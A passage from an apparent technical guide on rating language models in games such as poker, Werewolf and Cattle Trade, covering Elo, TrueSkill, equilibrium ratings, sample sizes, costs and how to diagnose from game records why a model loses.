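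*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreements between chip totals and head-to-head records in 900,000 hands of two-player poker between ten models. Grok 4 came third by chips, winning 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its average was raised by large wins like those against GPT-5 mini, the weakest model, which it beat in 90 percent of their matches. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 bb/100 overall, yet it won 65 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which lost only 15.2 bb/100 overall.

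A ranking by win rate can change depending on whether it counts games or matches. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) describes a playoff between 20 agents in a card game with hidden cards, where each match lasted 2,000 games. One agent won 64.6 percent of the games in the eight matches it won and 46.1 percent in the eleven it lost. It ranked second by games but ninth by matches. Of all 50 agents in the study, 23 move by two or more places when the ranking switches between games and matches.

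The measure should match the goal in the players' prompt. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' poker prompt instructs models to maximize their expected winnings, so chips won are a fairer measure than win rate. Win rate is fairer if the prompt instructs models only to win.

### Elo

Win rates and average scores both ignore the strength of the opponents. Elo ratings, which come from chess, correct for it. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, the expected result for A is

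E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In Patel's tournament, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6 are 430 rating points apart, so the higher-rated model's expected score against the other is 1/(1 + 10^(−430/400)), or about 92 percent. This is a prediction from the ratings, which also draw on games against other models.

Estimates of large rating gaps depend on very few upsets. If one model wins 23 of 25 games against another, the estimated gap is about 424 points. It would be about 346 points with 22 wins and 552 with 24.

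In the original system, ratings change after every game. The new rating is R_A + K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K controls how much one game can change a rating. Suppose a player rated 1500 beats one rated 1700, with K = 32. The winner's expected result, E, was 0.24, so the winner gains 32 × 0.76 ≈ 24 points and the loser drops by the same amount.

Elo updates ratings after each game, so recent results count more. This makes sense for people, who improve or get out of practice. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues point out in *Elo Uncovered* (2023) that researchers had hardly examined whether Elo suits language models. A fixed model's skill is constant, so the order of its games shouldn't matter. Most newer benchmarks therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same formula for the expected result but is fitted to all the games at once to find the ratings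 that make the results most likely.

Bradley-Terry also works with uneven schedules. *Age of LLM* (2026) uses it for a two-player strategy game in which the models had played between 3 and 15 matches each. But Bradley-Terry gives no finite rating to a model that never loses, because a higher rating always fits a perfect record better. The software has to add an assumption, such as a few imaginary draws, and that assumption determines how far ahead the undefeated model appears.

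### TrueSkill

TrueSkill gives each player two numbers, an estimate of skill (μ) and the uncertainty of that estimate (σ). It also handles teams and games with more than two players, which is why Cattle Trade and MindGames use it. In MindGames, every agent starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3.

TrueSkill assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game around its skill, with a standard deviation called β, usually 25/6. After a two-player game without a draw, the update works like this:

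1. Add up the uncertainty: c² = σ_winner² + σ_loser² + 2β².
2. Measure how expected the result was: t = (μ_winner − μ_loser)/c.
3. Calculate v = φ(t)/Φ(t) and w = v(v + t), where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t and Φ(t) is the area to its left. Both are larger for a surprising result.
4. Raise the winner's μ by vσ²/c and lower the loser's μ by the same formula, each with the player's own σ.
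5. Multiply each player's σ² by 1 − wσ²/c².

For two new players, σ² is 69.4 and β² is 17.4, so c² is 173.6 and c is 13.2. Since t is 0, v is 0.798 and w is 0.637. The winner's μ rises by 0.798 × 69.4/13.2 ≈ 4.2, to 29.2, and the loser's falls to 20.8. Both players' σ falls from 8.33 to 7.19.

If the winner then beats another newcomer, its μ rises by only 2.5, because it was the favourite. If it loses, its μ falls by 4.2.

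A ranking by μ alone can mislead when some players have few games. In the final stage of MindGames, the first agent on the Codenames list for unrestricted models had a rating of 31.4 ± 6.7 after winning its only game. The highest-rated agent with enough games to qualify had 30.4 ± 1.4 after 75 games. *MINDGAMES* deals with this by requiring a minimum number of games. Another common solution is to rank by μ − 3σ, a skill level that the player almost certainly exceeds. This gives the one-game agent 11.3 and the experienced one 26.2.

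TrueSkill uses the order in which players finish and ignores the margins between their scores. In Cattle Trade, the program TrackerAgent has a higher rating than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and won more often (53.6 percent of games against 44.9), although its median score was lower (3,550 against 3,930). Gemini 3 Flash is rated above TrackerAgent, at 30.1 to 28.7, but each rating has a σ of a little over 1, so the gap of 1.4 is smaller than the uncertainty of the difference.

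### Ratings from different pools of players

Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no prediction, so the reference point varies by benchmark. Game Arena gives its weakest chess model a rating of 0, while Clocktower Radio sets the average at 1500.

Giving two rankings the same zero point isn't enough to make them comparable, because games differ in how much luck they involve. In Game Arena, Gemini 3 Pro is 800 points ahead of GPT-5 mini in chess but only 151 points ahead in Werewolf. The better model wins less reliably there because Werewolf is a team game and the result depends partly on role.

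Even within the same game, an agent's rating changes with its opponents. Müller and Müller calculated TrueSkill for the same three programs in two sets of Cattle Trade games. EconomyAgent, whose code was identical in both, had a rating of 22.1 in the mixed tournament and 26.4 in games where each language model faced three programs. In MindGames, In2AI entered the same version of its trained model in two divisions, and it averaged 34.2 in the one for small models and 38.0 in the one for all models.

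The mismatch between win rate and rating can be much larger. RLGaming's Secret Mafia agent in the small-model division won 73.1 percent of its games and had a rating of 27.2, while another RLGaming agent in the other division won 75.0 percent and had a rating of 3.2. These numbers don't show which agent is better.

To compare players from two pools, a designer needs opponents that appear in both, such as frozen agents, and should then fit one rating model to all the games. The comparison becomes more reliable as more games connect the pools.

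### What a few games can show

Gemini 3 Flash won 67.9 percent of its 28 Cattle Trade games against three programs, which is 19 wins. If p is the observed win rate and n the number of games, the Wilson method gives a 95 percent interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For a model that won 19 of 28 games, the 95 percent confidence interval for its win rate is 49 to 82 percent, clearly above an equal share of 25 percent. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 14 of its 28 games, and its interval is 33 to 67 percent. Two equally good models would differ by at least five wins fairly often, so these games alone can't show which one is better.

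An undefeated record over a few matches is also weak evidence of a high win rate. In *Age of LLM*, GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, but the confidence interval for its win rate runs from 59 to 100 percent. A model that wins 59 percent of the time would win seven in a row about once in 40 attempts.

Ratings come from a more complicated calculation, so most benchmarks estimate their uncertainty with the bootstrap. The computer draws as many games as the record contains, at random and with repeats, and recalculates the ratings. It does this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of each model's ratings form its interval.

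*SocialGym* (2026) used this method to rank ten models in 18 games. Across all the games, the intervals separated 38 of the 45 pairs of models. When the ranking used only the two economic games, a bargaining game and the trading game Bohnanza, the intervals separated GPT-5-mini from the other nine models but did not separate those nine from each other. The nine were within 64 Elo points of each other, and the smallest model came second. The overall ranking mostly reflected the games with hidden roles, so it is a poor measure of bargaining.

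Requiring that two ratings' intervals don't overlap is stricter than necessary. If two independent ratings each have a margin of error of 5 points, the margin of error of their difference is √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points. A gap of 8 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though the intervals overlap.

### Deciding how many games to play

The number of games needed depends mainly on how small a difference the benchmark should detect. The next table shows roughly how many independent two-player games give an 80 percent chance of detecting that one model is better than the other, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

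| Better model's true win rate | Elo gap | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 191 | 30 |
| 60% | 70 | 195 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |

A designer could plan the games like this:

1. Choose the smallest difference that would matter, and read off the number of games. For an average score, run a small pilot to measure the standard deviation, then use n = (1.96 × standard deviation / margin)².
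2. Check that the sides are roughly equal by having one model play all the seats.
3. Make a block of games from each random deal, so that every model plays every seat or role, as with duplicate poker hands.
4. Save the random seeds and give later models the same deals.
5. Calculate the uncertainty from whole blocks, because games with the same cards aren't independent.
6. Fix the number of games in advance. Stopping as soon as one model seems to be ahead finds false differences much more often than 5 percent of the time.

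Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that their Werewolf game favored the village. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight seats under standard rules, the village won 73.4 percent of 500 games. The Seer could reveal their role immediately and rely on the Doctor's protection every night. They then stopped the Doctor from protecting themselves or the same player twice in a row, made tied votes eliminate nobody, and rotated who spoke and voted first. With these changes, the village's win rate fell to 56.7 percent. The balance might differ for other models, since the test used only one.

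The MindGames Reference Set shows how the third step works. It has 30 Colonel Blotto games, five for each combination of three opponents and two seats, and 36 Codenames games, three for each combination of four roles and three teammates. The Secret Mafia schedule balances the seats, but the game's normal shuffle assigns the roles, so the number of games in each role can vary.

Game Arena's poker is an example of the fifth step. Its models retain information from earlier hands within each run of 100, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resample whole runs. Treating the hands as independent would probably have made the intervals too narrow.

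Playing a fixed number of games per pair wastes money on one-sided pairings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues propose giving more games to pairs that are still close. A designer who does this should write the rule down before the tournament, for the same reason as in the sixth step.

### What the games cost

Provost and colleagues spent $1,915 and 636 hours of running time on GPT-5.4's 5,000 poker hands at the highest reasoning setting, and the result had a margin of error of ±7.3 bb/100. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so halving it would take four times as many hands, or about $7,660 and 2,500 hours. Playing hands in parallel would take less time but cost the same.

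High reasoning settings can be poor value for ranking. GPT-5.3 cost $1,041 to run at extra-high reasoning and $288 at high reasoning. It lost 2.2 fewer big blinds per 100 hands at the extra-high setting, but the margin of error on that difference is almost 10. Running all 14 language models cost $5,208 in total.

Clocktower games cost more. Patel spent $20,000 on 386 games, or about $52 per game, though that total includes building the harness. At that price, the 195 games needed to detect a 60–40 advantage between two models would cost about $10,000. A rating system needs fewer games for each pair because it also uses results against shared opponents, but only if the rating model's assumptions hold.

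The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 190 for 20. Partly for this reason, *BotzoneBench* (2026) proposes using fixed game programs of graded strength as opponents. With five programs, 20 models need 100 pairings, and each new model adds five. As with GTO Wizard's poker program, the results show how well the models play against the programs but not which model would win a direct match.

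Budget limits can also mean that a benchmark runs fewer games than planned. When Google announced Game Arena in 2025, it promised more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. The 2026 report used 40 chess games per pair, which leaves a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for two evenly matched models.

### Cycles and copies

A single rating assumes that the players can be put in order. Suppose that model A beats B in 90 percent of games, B beats C in 90 percent, and C beats A in 90 percent. Each model wins 90 percent of its games against one opponent and 10 percent against the other, so they all average 50 percent and have equal Elo ratings. Elo then predicts an even game for pairings that are actually 90–10.

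Now a company enters a second copy of B, which plays exactly like the first.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against copy of B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 90% | 90% | 10% | 63% |
| B | 10% | | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Copy of B | 10% | 50% | | 90% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 10% | | 37% |

No model has improved, but A now ranks first because the pool contains more of the opponent it does best against. A Bradley-Terry fit puts A about 144 Elo points ahead of C and predicts that A would win 70 percent of their games, but A actually wins 10 percent.

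Near-copies are common because companies enter several versions of the same model and teams submit variants of one agent. In2AI's variants took seven of the first ten places on the MindGames Blotto list for unrestricted models. An agent weak against In2AI's style would have lost to many of them.

Real cycles are harder to establish. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues checked which of eight models beat which more often across 31,472 games of Werewolf and found no cycles. Random samples of 1,000 of those games contained about two cycles each on average. These arose by chance, so a cycle in a small tournament may disappear with more games.

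### Equilibrium ratings

An equilibrium rating weights opponents instead of counting every entry equally. The weights come from a game in which two people each choose a model and the models play each other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, someone who always chooses A will lose to someone who chooses C. At equilibrium, both people choose each model a third of the time, and every model wins half its games against that mixture. If someone adds a copy of B, the two copies share B's third, so A still averages 50 percent against the mixture.

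Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use this idea to rank chatbots from comparisons of their answers. Their evaluation is a game with three players:

- The "king" chooses a model and earns up to 1 point if its answer is better than the rival's, or loses up to 1 if it is worse.
- The "rebel" chooses the rival model and gets the opposite result. If it chooses the same model as the king, it loses 1 point.
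- The prompt player chooses the question and earns the size of the difference between the answers, so it favours questions that separate the models.

A model's rating is what the king would earn by always choosing that model while the other two players keep to their equilibrium choices, minus what the king earns at equilibrium. A model rated 0 therefore does as well as the equilibrium mixture.

Most games of this kind have several equilibria, which can produce different ratings. A common rule is to prefer the equilibrium that spreads the choices most evenly, but copies of a model can distort this too. For example, an even spread over two models gives each a half, but if one of them has two extra copies, that model gets three quarters of an even spread over the four entries.

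Liu and colleagues therefore invented affinity entropy, a measure of evenness that takes similarity into account. It gives any two choices a similarity of exp(−D/(2s)²), where D is the average squared difference between their payoffs and s is a setting. Choices that always earn the same payoff have a similarity of 1 and together count as one choice.

The method was tested on 17 models and 500 prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro's Elo rank fell sharply when 250 repeated prompts on which it did badly were added, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500 added prompts.

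The method has several limits. Its guarantee covers only exact copies, although ratings changed gradually when Liu and colleagues added near-copies. The calculation also needs a result for every combination, which meant 500 × 17² = 144,500 table entries in their test. If games are expensive to run, many entries would rest on only a few of them. Finally, the ratings depend on the quality of the results. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers in the experiment and also came first, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured itself. Games avoid this problem because their rules decide the winner.

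Unlike an average, an equilibrium rating measures a model against the opponents and tasks that matter most at equilibrium, which may differ from those a typical user faces.

### How Game Arena rates Werewolf players

Game Arena adapts the three-player method to Werewolf by replacing prompts with roles. The first player chooses a role, such as Seer or Werewolf, and the other two each choose a model. The second player's payoff is the win rate of their model in that role minus that of the third player's model, and the third player's payoff is the negative of that. The first player's payoff is the absolute difference between the two win rates. If the models win 65 and 45 percent of games as Werewolves but 55 and 57 percent as Villagers, the first player gets 20 points for choosing Werewolf and 2 for choosing Villager.

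Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculate the ratings as follows:

1. They calculate each model's win rate in each role.
2. They convert every comparison into the probability that one model's win rate is higher than the other's, treating both rates as uncertain. Noisy comparisons end up close to 50 percent, so they have less influence.
3. They find a correlated equilibrium, in which a referee draws a role and two models together and no player gains by ignoring the draw. Among the possible equilibria they choose the one with the most even spread.
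4. They rate each model by its average result against the opponents and roles in that draw.
5. They repeat the calculation on 1,000 bootstrap samples to find the intervals.

They chose this kind of equilibrium because an ordinary one might concentrate on a single role and make the rating depend on that role's noise. As written, the formula in the second step uses the uncertainty of a single game, √(p(1 − p)), which doesn't shrink as more games are played. Even a well-established difference therefore counts as a weak one. For example, win rates of 60 and 50 percent give a probability of about 56 percent, however many games are played.

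They also mention only maximum entropy, not Liu and colleagues' correction for copies. If they used ordinary entropy, copies could still affect the ratings.

The next table compares the equilibrium ratings with Elo ratings from the same games, with 95 percent intervals.

| Model | Equilibrium rating | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) |
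| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 |

Elo and the equilibrium method give the same order, as do two voting methods that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried. This is unsurprising when there are no cycles and every model plays many games in each role. The equilibrium method separates Gemini 3 Flash from GPT-5.2 more clearly than Elo does, but Elo separates GPT-5.2 from Claude Opus 4.5 more clearly, so the table only partly supports their argument that the equilibrium method distinguishes models better. For a benchmark like this, Elo would have been enough to find the order, and separate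 win rates for each role would show most of what the equilibrium adds.

### Separating failures from losses

None of these ratings distinguishes a model that plays badly from one that fails to finish its games. Suppose two models play an opponent that always finishes its games. The first forfeits 20 percent of its games by sending illegal moves but wins 70 percent of the games it finishes, so it wins 56 percent overall. The second never forfeits and wins 55 percent. Their win rates and Elo ratings are almost identical, but a better reply format might raise the first model's win rate to 70 percent without changing the second's.

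*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* presents a two-part statistical model. The first part estimates the chance that a game ends early because of a timeout or repeated illegal moves. The second estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss if the game finishes. The data come from about 38,000 two-player matches in TextArena, the collection of text games that MindGames uses. The matches cover 30 games and include 57 models and some human players.

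Both parts describe each model and each game with the same small set of skill scores. A model's results in one game therefore help predict its results in another, which is useful when many pairs of models have played each other only a few times. The scores can also rank models, show which ones have similar strengths, and help predict performance on other tasks, such as math problems.

A simpler version is to publish the share of games a model finishes and its win rate in those games. The win rate can overstate the skill of a model that fails to finish mostly when it is losing. In Game Arena's chess games, weaker models needed far more retries after illegal moves than strong ones, and in games with many retries, only about 10 to 20 percent of the retries came in the first half of the game. Models often made illegal moves that left their own king in check.

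## Finding out from game records why a model loses

A rating shows how much a model loses but not why. A poker player that misreads its cards and one that reads them correctly but never bluffs can have the same rating, although they need different fixes. You can often tell them apart from game records if the harness saved enough information.

### From a loss to a cause

A designer could study the records like this:

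1. Save the full state of the game at every turn, the exact text the model received, its stated reasoning, its raw reply and the move the engine applied. Without the raw reply, a formatting error can look like a bad move. Xie and colleagues also save the random seed, the payoffs and whether players could talk.
2. Pick the decisions that cost the most, and include some from games the model won. A mistake that is just as common in wins as in losses probably doesn't decide many games.
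3. Have a program compare the model's claims about cards, money and legal moves with the saved state.
4. Find the first wrong step in the reasoning and sort it into one of the five kinds in the next table. Later errors often follow from the first.
5. Put the model back in the same position, change one thing, and compare many replies with many replies to the original prompt.
6. Play whole games with the change, since a better move in one position may not improve results.

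| Kind of mistake | Sign in the record | Change that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the rules | Plans that the rules don't allow | Restate the rule just before the move |
| Losing track of the state | Wrong cards, money or past moves | Supply a correct summary |
| Miscalculating | Right inputs, wrong number | Supply the number or a calculator |
| Misjudging the opponent | Poor forecasts of the opponent's moves | Supply the opponent's true habits |
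| Choosing badly | Everything above is right, but the move is poor | Supply the average result of each move |

The same mistake can have several causes. A model that overbids in Cattle Trade may have misunderstood the rule or added up its money wrongly. If the overbids stop when the harness does the adding, arithmetic was probably the problem.

The replays need large samples. Suppose a model folds in 60 of 100 replies to the original prompt and in 30 of 100 when the prompt includes the odds. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 replies to each prompt, a difference of 12 folds to 6 could still be due to chance.

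### Sub-questions that a program can check

*GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) automated the checking of claims. It splits each decision in eight games into two or three sub-questions, which the model must answer in a fixed format before it moves. A program works out the correct answers. In Texas hold'em, the model first finds its two cards in a list of starting hands and copies their chance of winning. Once there are shared cards, it also names its best five-card hand. In a negotiation game, the model first calculates how much the opponent's latest proposal is worth to it, then how much its own is worth.

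Seventeen models, all now old, played 20 matches per pair in each game. These are some of the results in hold'em, where the last column runs from −1 to 1:

| Model | Found its hand in the list | Named its best hand | Game result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 75% | +0.50 |
| Gemini-Pro | 16% | 4% | +0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 57% | +0.37 |
| Mistral Nemo | 19% | 7% | +0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 92% | 44% | −0.19 |
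| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 36% | −0.23 |
| Random moves | | | −0.56 |

Averaged over all eight games, scores on the sub-questions have a correlation of 0.92 with game results across the 17 models, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the scores are highly predictive. In hold'em alone, the correlation is only 0.32. The hold'em sub-questions cover only the model's own cards, while the result also depends on the opponent's cards, the size of the bets and luck.

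The score also counts every error equally. Llama 3.1 70B sometimes mistook two pair for a full house, bet heavily and lost all its chips, so a single misreading could lose it more chips than many small errors. In the video game Pong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted the ball's position correctly 94 percent of the time but still missed some balls. It kept trying to centre its paddle on the ball, although the prompt advised using the paddle's corner. A calculator would not have helped, because the error was in the choice of move.

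A model can also score low because it didn't report its answers. DeepSeek-R1 drew 8–8 with o1-preview at Connect Four but scored 0.18 on the sub-questions to o1-preview's 0.85. Lin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often left out its answers or ignored the required format.

The sub-questions also change how a model plays, because the prompts that contain them teach strategy. With these prompts, GPT-4o won 18 of 20 games of tic-tac-toe against a copy of itself that was only told to move. A designer who wants to diagnose ordinary play should therefore use sub-questions in only some games and check whether the results differ.

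### Predicting other players' games

A model that loses to a predictable opponent may have missed the pattern, or it may have seen it and responded badly. *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025) distinguishes these causes by having the model watch a game instead of playing it. Two programs play 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and after the first ten rounds the model starts guessing each player's strategy from a list of 19. Most of these strategies choose each move with fixed probabilities, and three react to earlier play. Wang and Liu calculate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from each pair of guesses and compare them with the true chances.

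The next table shows how often each model named both strategies correctly.

| Model | One player always chooses paper | Both players mix | One player reacts to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.5% | 41.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last column is hard to interpret because Wang and Liu describe the non-reacting player once as completely random and once as favouring paper.

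A model can score well at forecasting outcomes without identifying the players' strategies. In the match where both players mix, the first player wins 25 percent of rounds, loses 33 percent and draws 42 percent. Forecasting a third for each outcome would give a Brier score, the sum of the squared errors, of about 0.014, where the worst possible score is 2. GPT-4o mini's Brier score stayed low throughout this match, although the model never identified the strategies. A designer should therefore compare every forecast with a constant guess, and use matches with lopsided results.

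The same test works during a poker game. Before each bet, the harness can prompt the model to estimate how likely the opponent is to fold, then compare the forecasts with what happens over many hands. If the forecasts are accurate and the bets still lose money, the problem is more likely to be the model's choice of moves.

### Three failures in poker reasoning

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined models' written reasoning in limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes, and Leduc hold'em, a six-card game with one private card per player and one shared card. Eight models played 100 games against each of several poker programs, swapping seats halfway and replaying the same random seeds. In Leduc, every model lost to CFR+, a program that calculates near-equilibrium play.

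Dai and colleagues identified three failures:

- **Rules of thumb.** The model relies on impressions, such as having a high card, instead of comparing its chance of winning with the price of a call.
- **Factual misunderstanding.** The model is wrong about the strength of its hand, the odds or the cards the opponent could hold.
- **Reasoning that doesn't match the move.** The model argues for one action and takes another.

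GPT-4.1-mini measured the failures by scoring samples of 20 pieces of reasoning per model from 0 to 2, where 2 is best. When scoring factual accuracy, it also received winning chances calculated by a program. The table gives the scores in Leduc and the chips won or lost against CFR+.

| Model | Sound principles | Correct facts | Move matches reasoning | Chips against CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 | −114 |
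| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 | −25 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 | −24 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 | −8 |

Making moves that didn't match their reasoning was the smallest problem for nearly every model. A score of 1.85 over 20 samples means o4-mini lost only 3 of 40 points, which could be one outright contradiction and one partial one. Wrong facts were a much bigger weakness in the small models, but this category combines several of the five kinds of mistake. A model that misreads its card and one that miscalculates its odds both score badly on facts, so the score doesn't show which aid would help.

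One published example also doesn't fit its label. Dai and colleagues say that Qwen2.5-3B judges a hand too weak to play and then raises. But in the transcript they print, the model calls the two of clubs and ten of hearts a "suited connector" (two cards of the same suit and neighbouring rank) and recommends the raise it then makes. Its move matches its reasoning, and its mistake is misclassifying the hand.

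### What a poker solver changed

Dai and colleagues first tried to correct the failures through training. They gave Qwen2.5-7B about 5,000 examples of expert-style reasoning, then used a solver's calculations to reward good moves. They trained a second version, ToolPoker, to send a description of the situation to a solver, which returns its recommended move, the chances of winning and the hands each player is likely to hold.

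| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Sound principles, Leduc | Correct facts, Leduc | Chips against CFR+, Leduc | Chips against DeepCFR, limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.86 | −68.5 | −101.0 |
| Trained to reason | 1.93 | 1.06 | −34.0 | −70.2 |
| Trained to use the solver | 1.96 | 1.95 | −3.0 | −5.0 |

DeepCFR is related to CFR+ and uses a neural network to handle larger games. Training the model to reason nearly maximised its score for principles but barely improved the accuracy of its facts. Its explanations began to sound expert before its play reached that level, which is a reason not to judge a player by how professional its explanations look.

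The solver almost eliminated the losses. The model still sometimes described the situation wrongly when it called the solver, or ignored the move the solver returned. When Dai and colleagues trained the model without the reward for matching the solver's move, it lost 54.5 chips to CFR+ even though it could still use the solver.

This experiment doesn't show that bad arithmetic caused the original losses, because the solver supplied a recommended move as well as the numbers. In a cleaner test, the solver would return only the chance of winning and leave the decision to the model. If the losses then stayed high, the model would be choosing badly even with the right numbers.

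### Scoring moves, reasons and messages separately

M3-Bench scores moves, reasons and messages separately, which can show where a failure lies. Fixed rules score the moves, for example by counting how often a player bets each card in Kuhn poker. A judge model scores the stated reasons on eight qualities, including self-interest, intent to deceive and attention to the opponent. It must quote the words that support its scores and flag weak evidence. The judge also gives every message one of 15 labels, such as promise, threat or accusation, and checks whether later moves are consistent with it. It assesses each record five times, and the benchmark uses the median score or the most common label.

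The standard deviation of the three scores measures how much they differ. In Kuhn poker, GPT-5 pro scored 88 for its moves, 92 for its reasons and 60 for its messages, a standard deviation of about 14 points. The low message score is a reason to examine what it communicated. A small standard deviation doesn't show that a model plays well, since a model that scores 50 on all three has a standard deviation of zero.

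The scores can show a change of plan before the moves do. In one ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the last.

| Rounds | Self-interest in its reasons | Commitment in its messages | Score for its moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 34 | 79 | 95 |
| 4 to 9 | 63 | 55 | 93 |
| 10 | 94 | 22 | 12 |

The model's reasons became more selfish and its promises vaguer while its moves still looked friendly. Defecting in the last round earns more points because the other player can't retaliate, so the low score given to that move measures trustworthiness, not skill. A designer who wants to know why a model loses should distinguish between the two.

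### Measures that mislead

A bluff rate means little without knowing when bluffing is profitable. If a player bluffs by betting *b* chips into a pot of *P*, and would otherwise win nothing, the bluff makes money when the opponent folds more than *b*/(*P* + *b*) of the time. Suppose two models both bluff 100 chips into a pot of 100 with 20 percent of their weak hands. One faces opponents who fold 70 percent of the time and gains 40 chips per bluff, while the other faces opponents who fold 30 percent of the time and loses 40. The average gain per bluff distinguishes the two models even though their bluff rates are the same.

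The right bluffing rate also depends on the rest of the player's strategy. In Kuhn poker, betting 10 percent of Jacks is correct for a first player who bets 30 percent of Kings, but too rare for one who bets every King.

A model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its move, so Xie and colleagues use it only to measure how good and consistent the explanation is. A designer can test an explanation by changing the fact it relies on. If a model says it folded because its card was weak, the designer can replay the position with a strong card. If the model still folds, it probably had another reason.

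A judge model also makes errors. In the study by Dai and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini graded its own reasoning along with that of the other models, and got the best score for facts in Leduc. They validated the judge on 20 expert-style samples written with GPT-5, and it gave all of them full marks. This shows that the judge accepts good reasoning, but not that it catches bad reasoning. GPT-5 as a second judge agreed to within 0.04 points, but only on reasoning from the solver-assisted model, which was nearly all good. In a stronger check by Xie and colleagues, three experts annotated 200 games and mostly agreed with the judge.

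A designer can also directly estimate how often the judge misses errors by changing one card or number in copies of good reasoning and counting how many of these changes it detects. Programs should check anything they can, such as cards, sums and legal moves, so that the judge has less to get wrong.

### A worked example: folding king-ten

Dai and colleagues publish GPT-4o's reply in a hand of limit hold'em. GPT-4o has the king of spades and the ten of clubs and has already paid the small blind of 1 chip. The pot holds 3 chips. It can fold, call for 1 more chip, or raise. It folds. The five kinds of mistake suggest these checks:

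1. **Rules.** The prompt contains an error, stating that each player gets one private card but listing two. GPT-4o discusses the hand as a king and a ten of different suits, so this probably did no harm.
2. **State.** GPT-4o has the cards and the pot right. But it writes that the small blind has the advantage of acting first after the flop. The advantage is really that the small blind acts last.
3. **Calculation.** GPT-4o never compares the price with its chances. Calling costs 1 chip for a share of a 4-chip pot, so it needs to win 25 percent of the time. Dai and colleagues put its chance at about 60 percent. If nobody bets again, calling averages 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4 chips and folding loses 1, so the fold costs about 1.4 chips.
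4. **Opponent.** The other player has only paid a forced bet, so there is almost nothing to misjudge yet.
5. **Choice.** The reasoning first describes the hand as playable, then as too weak to continue, and then favours folding. Its last sentence concludes that the best decision is to call, but the answer is to fold.

This leaves two likely causes. GPT-4o may have undervalued the hand, or it may have settled on calling and then given the wrong answer. Replays can separate them:

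| Replay the position 100 times with | What it would suggest if GPT-4o stopped folding |
|---|---|
| No change | The fold was a rare slip |
| The number of private cards corrected | The faulty prompt mattered |
| The 25 percent price and 60 percent chance added | It had undervalued the hand |
| An instruction to repeat its final conclusion as its move | It had failed to act on its conclusion |

Before fixing a mistake, the designer should check how much of the loss it caused. GPT-4o lost 167 chips to DeepCFR in 100 games. Ten folds like this one would account for only about 14 of those chips, so most of the loss would have to come from other decisions.

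## What a score shows beyond the game

A score in Cattle Trade or poker directly measures how well a model plays that game under the test conditions. People often draw wider conclusions from it, such as that the model is capable in general, would negotiate well for a company, or tends to lie. Each of these needs separate evidence.

### Agreement with general rankings

Müller and Müller compare their Cattle Trade ranking with two general rankings. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines results from standard tests into one number.

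| Model | Cattle Trade (TrueSkill) | Chatbot Arena (Elo) | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 1474 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 1439 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 1453 | 43 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 1423 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 1406 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 1408 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 1380 | Not listed |

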